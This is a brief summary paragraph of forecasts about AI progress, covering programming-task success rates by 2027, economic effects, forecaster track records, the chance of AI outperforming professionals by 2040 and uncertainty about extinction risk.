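> AI can do some serious intellectual work, including proving famous theorems, but most of its work still needs checking. It is improving quickly, at least in software and mathematics. By the end of 2027, public models will probably (80–90%) succeed at four in five test programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. AI has had little effect on the economy as a whole so far, and its effect on junior office jobs is unclear. AI company leaders tend to predict advances too early, but most forecasters have underestimated progress. The chance that AI will outperform top professionals in every kind of office work by 2040 is between 20% and 80%. Nobody has a well-founded probability of human extinction from AI, but that doesn't make the risk zero.
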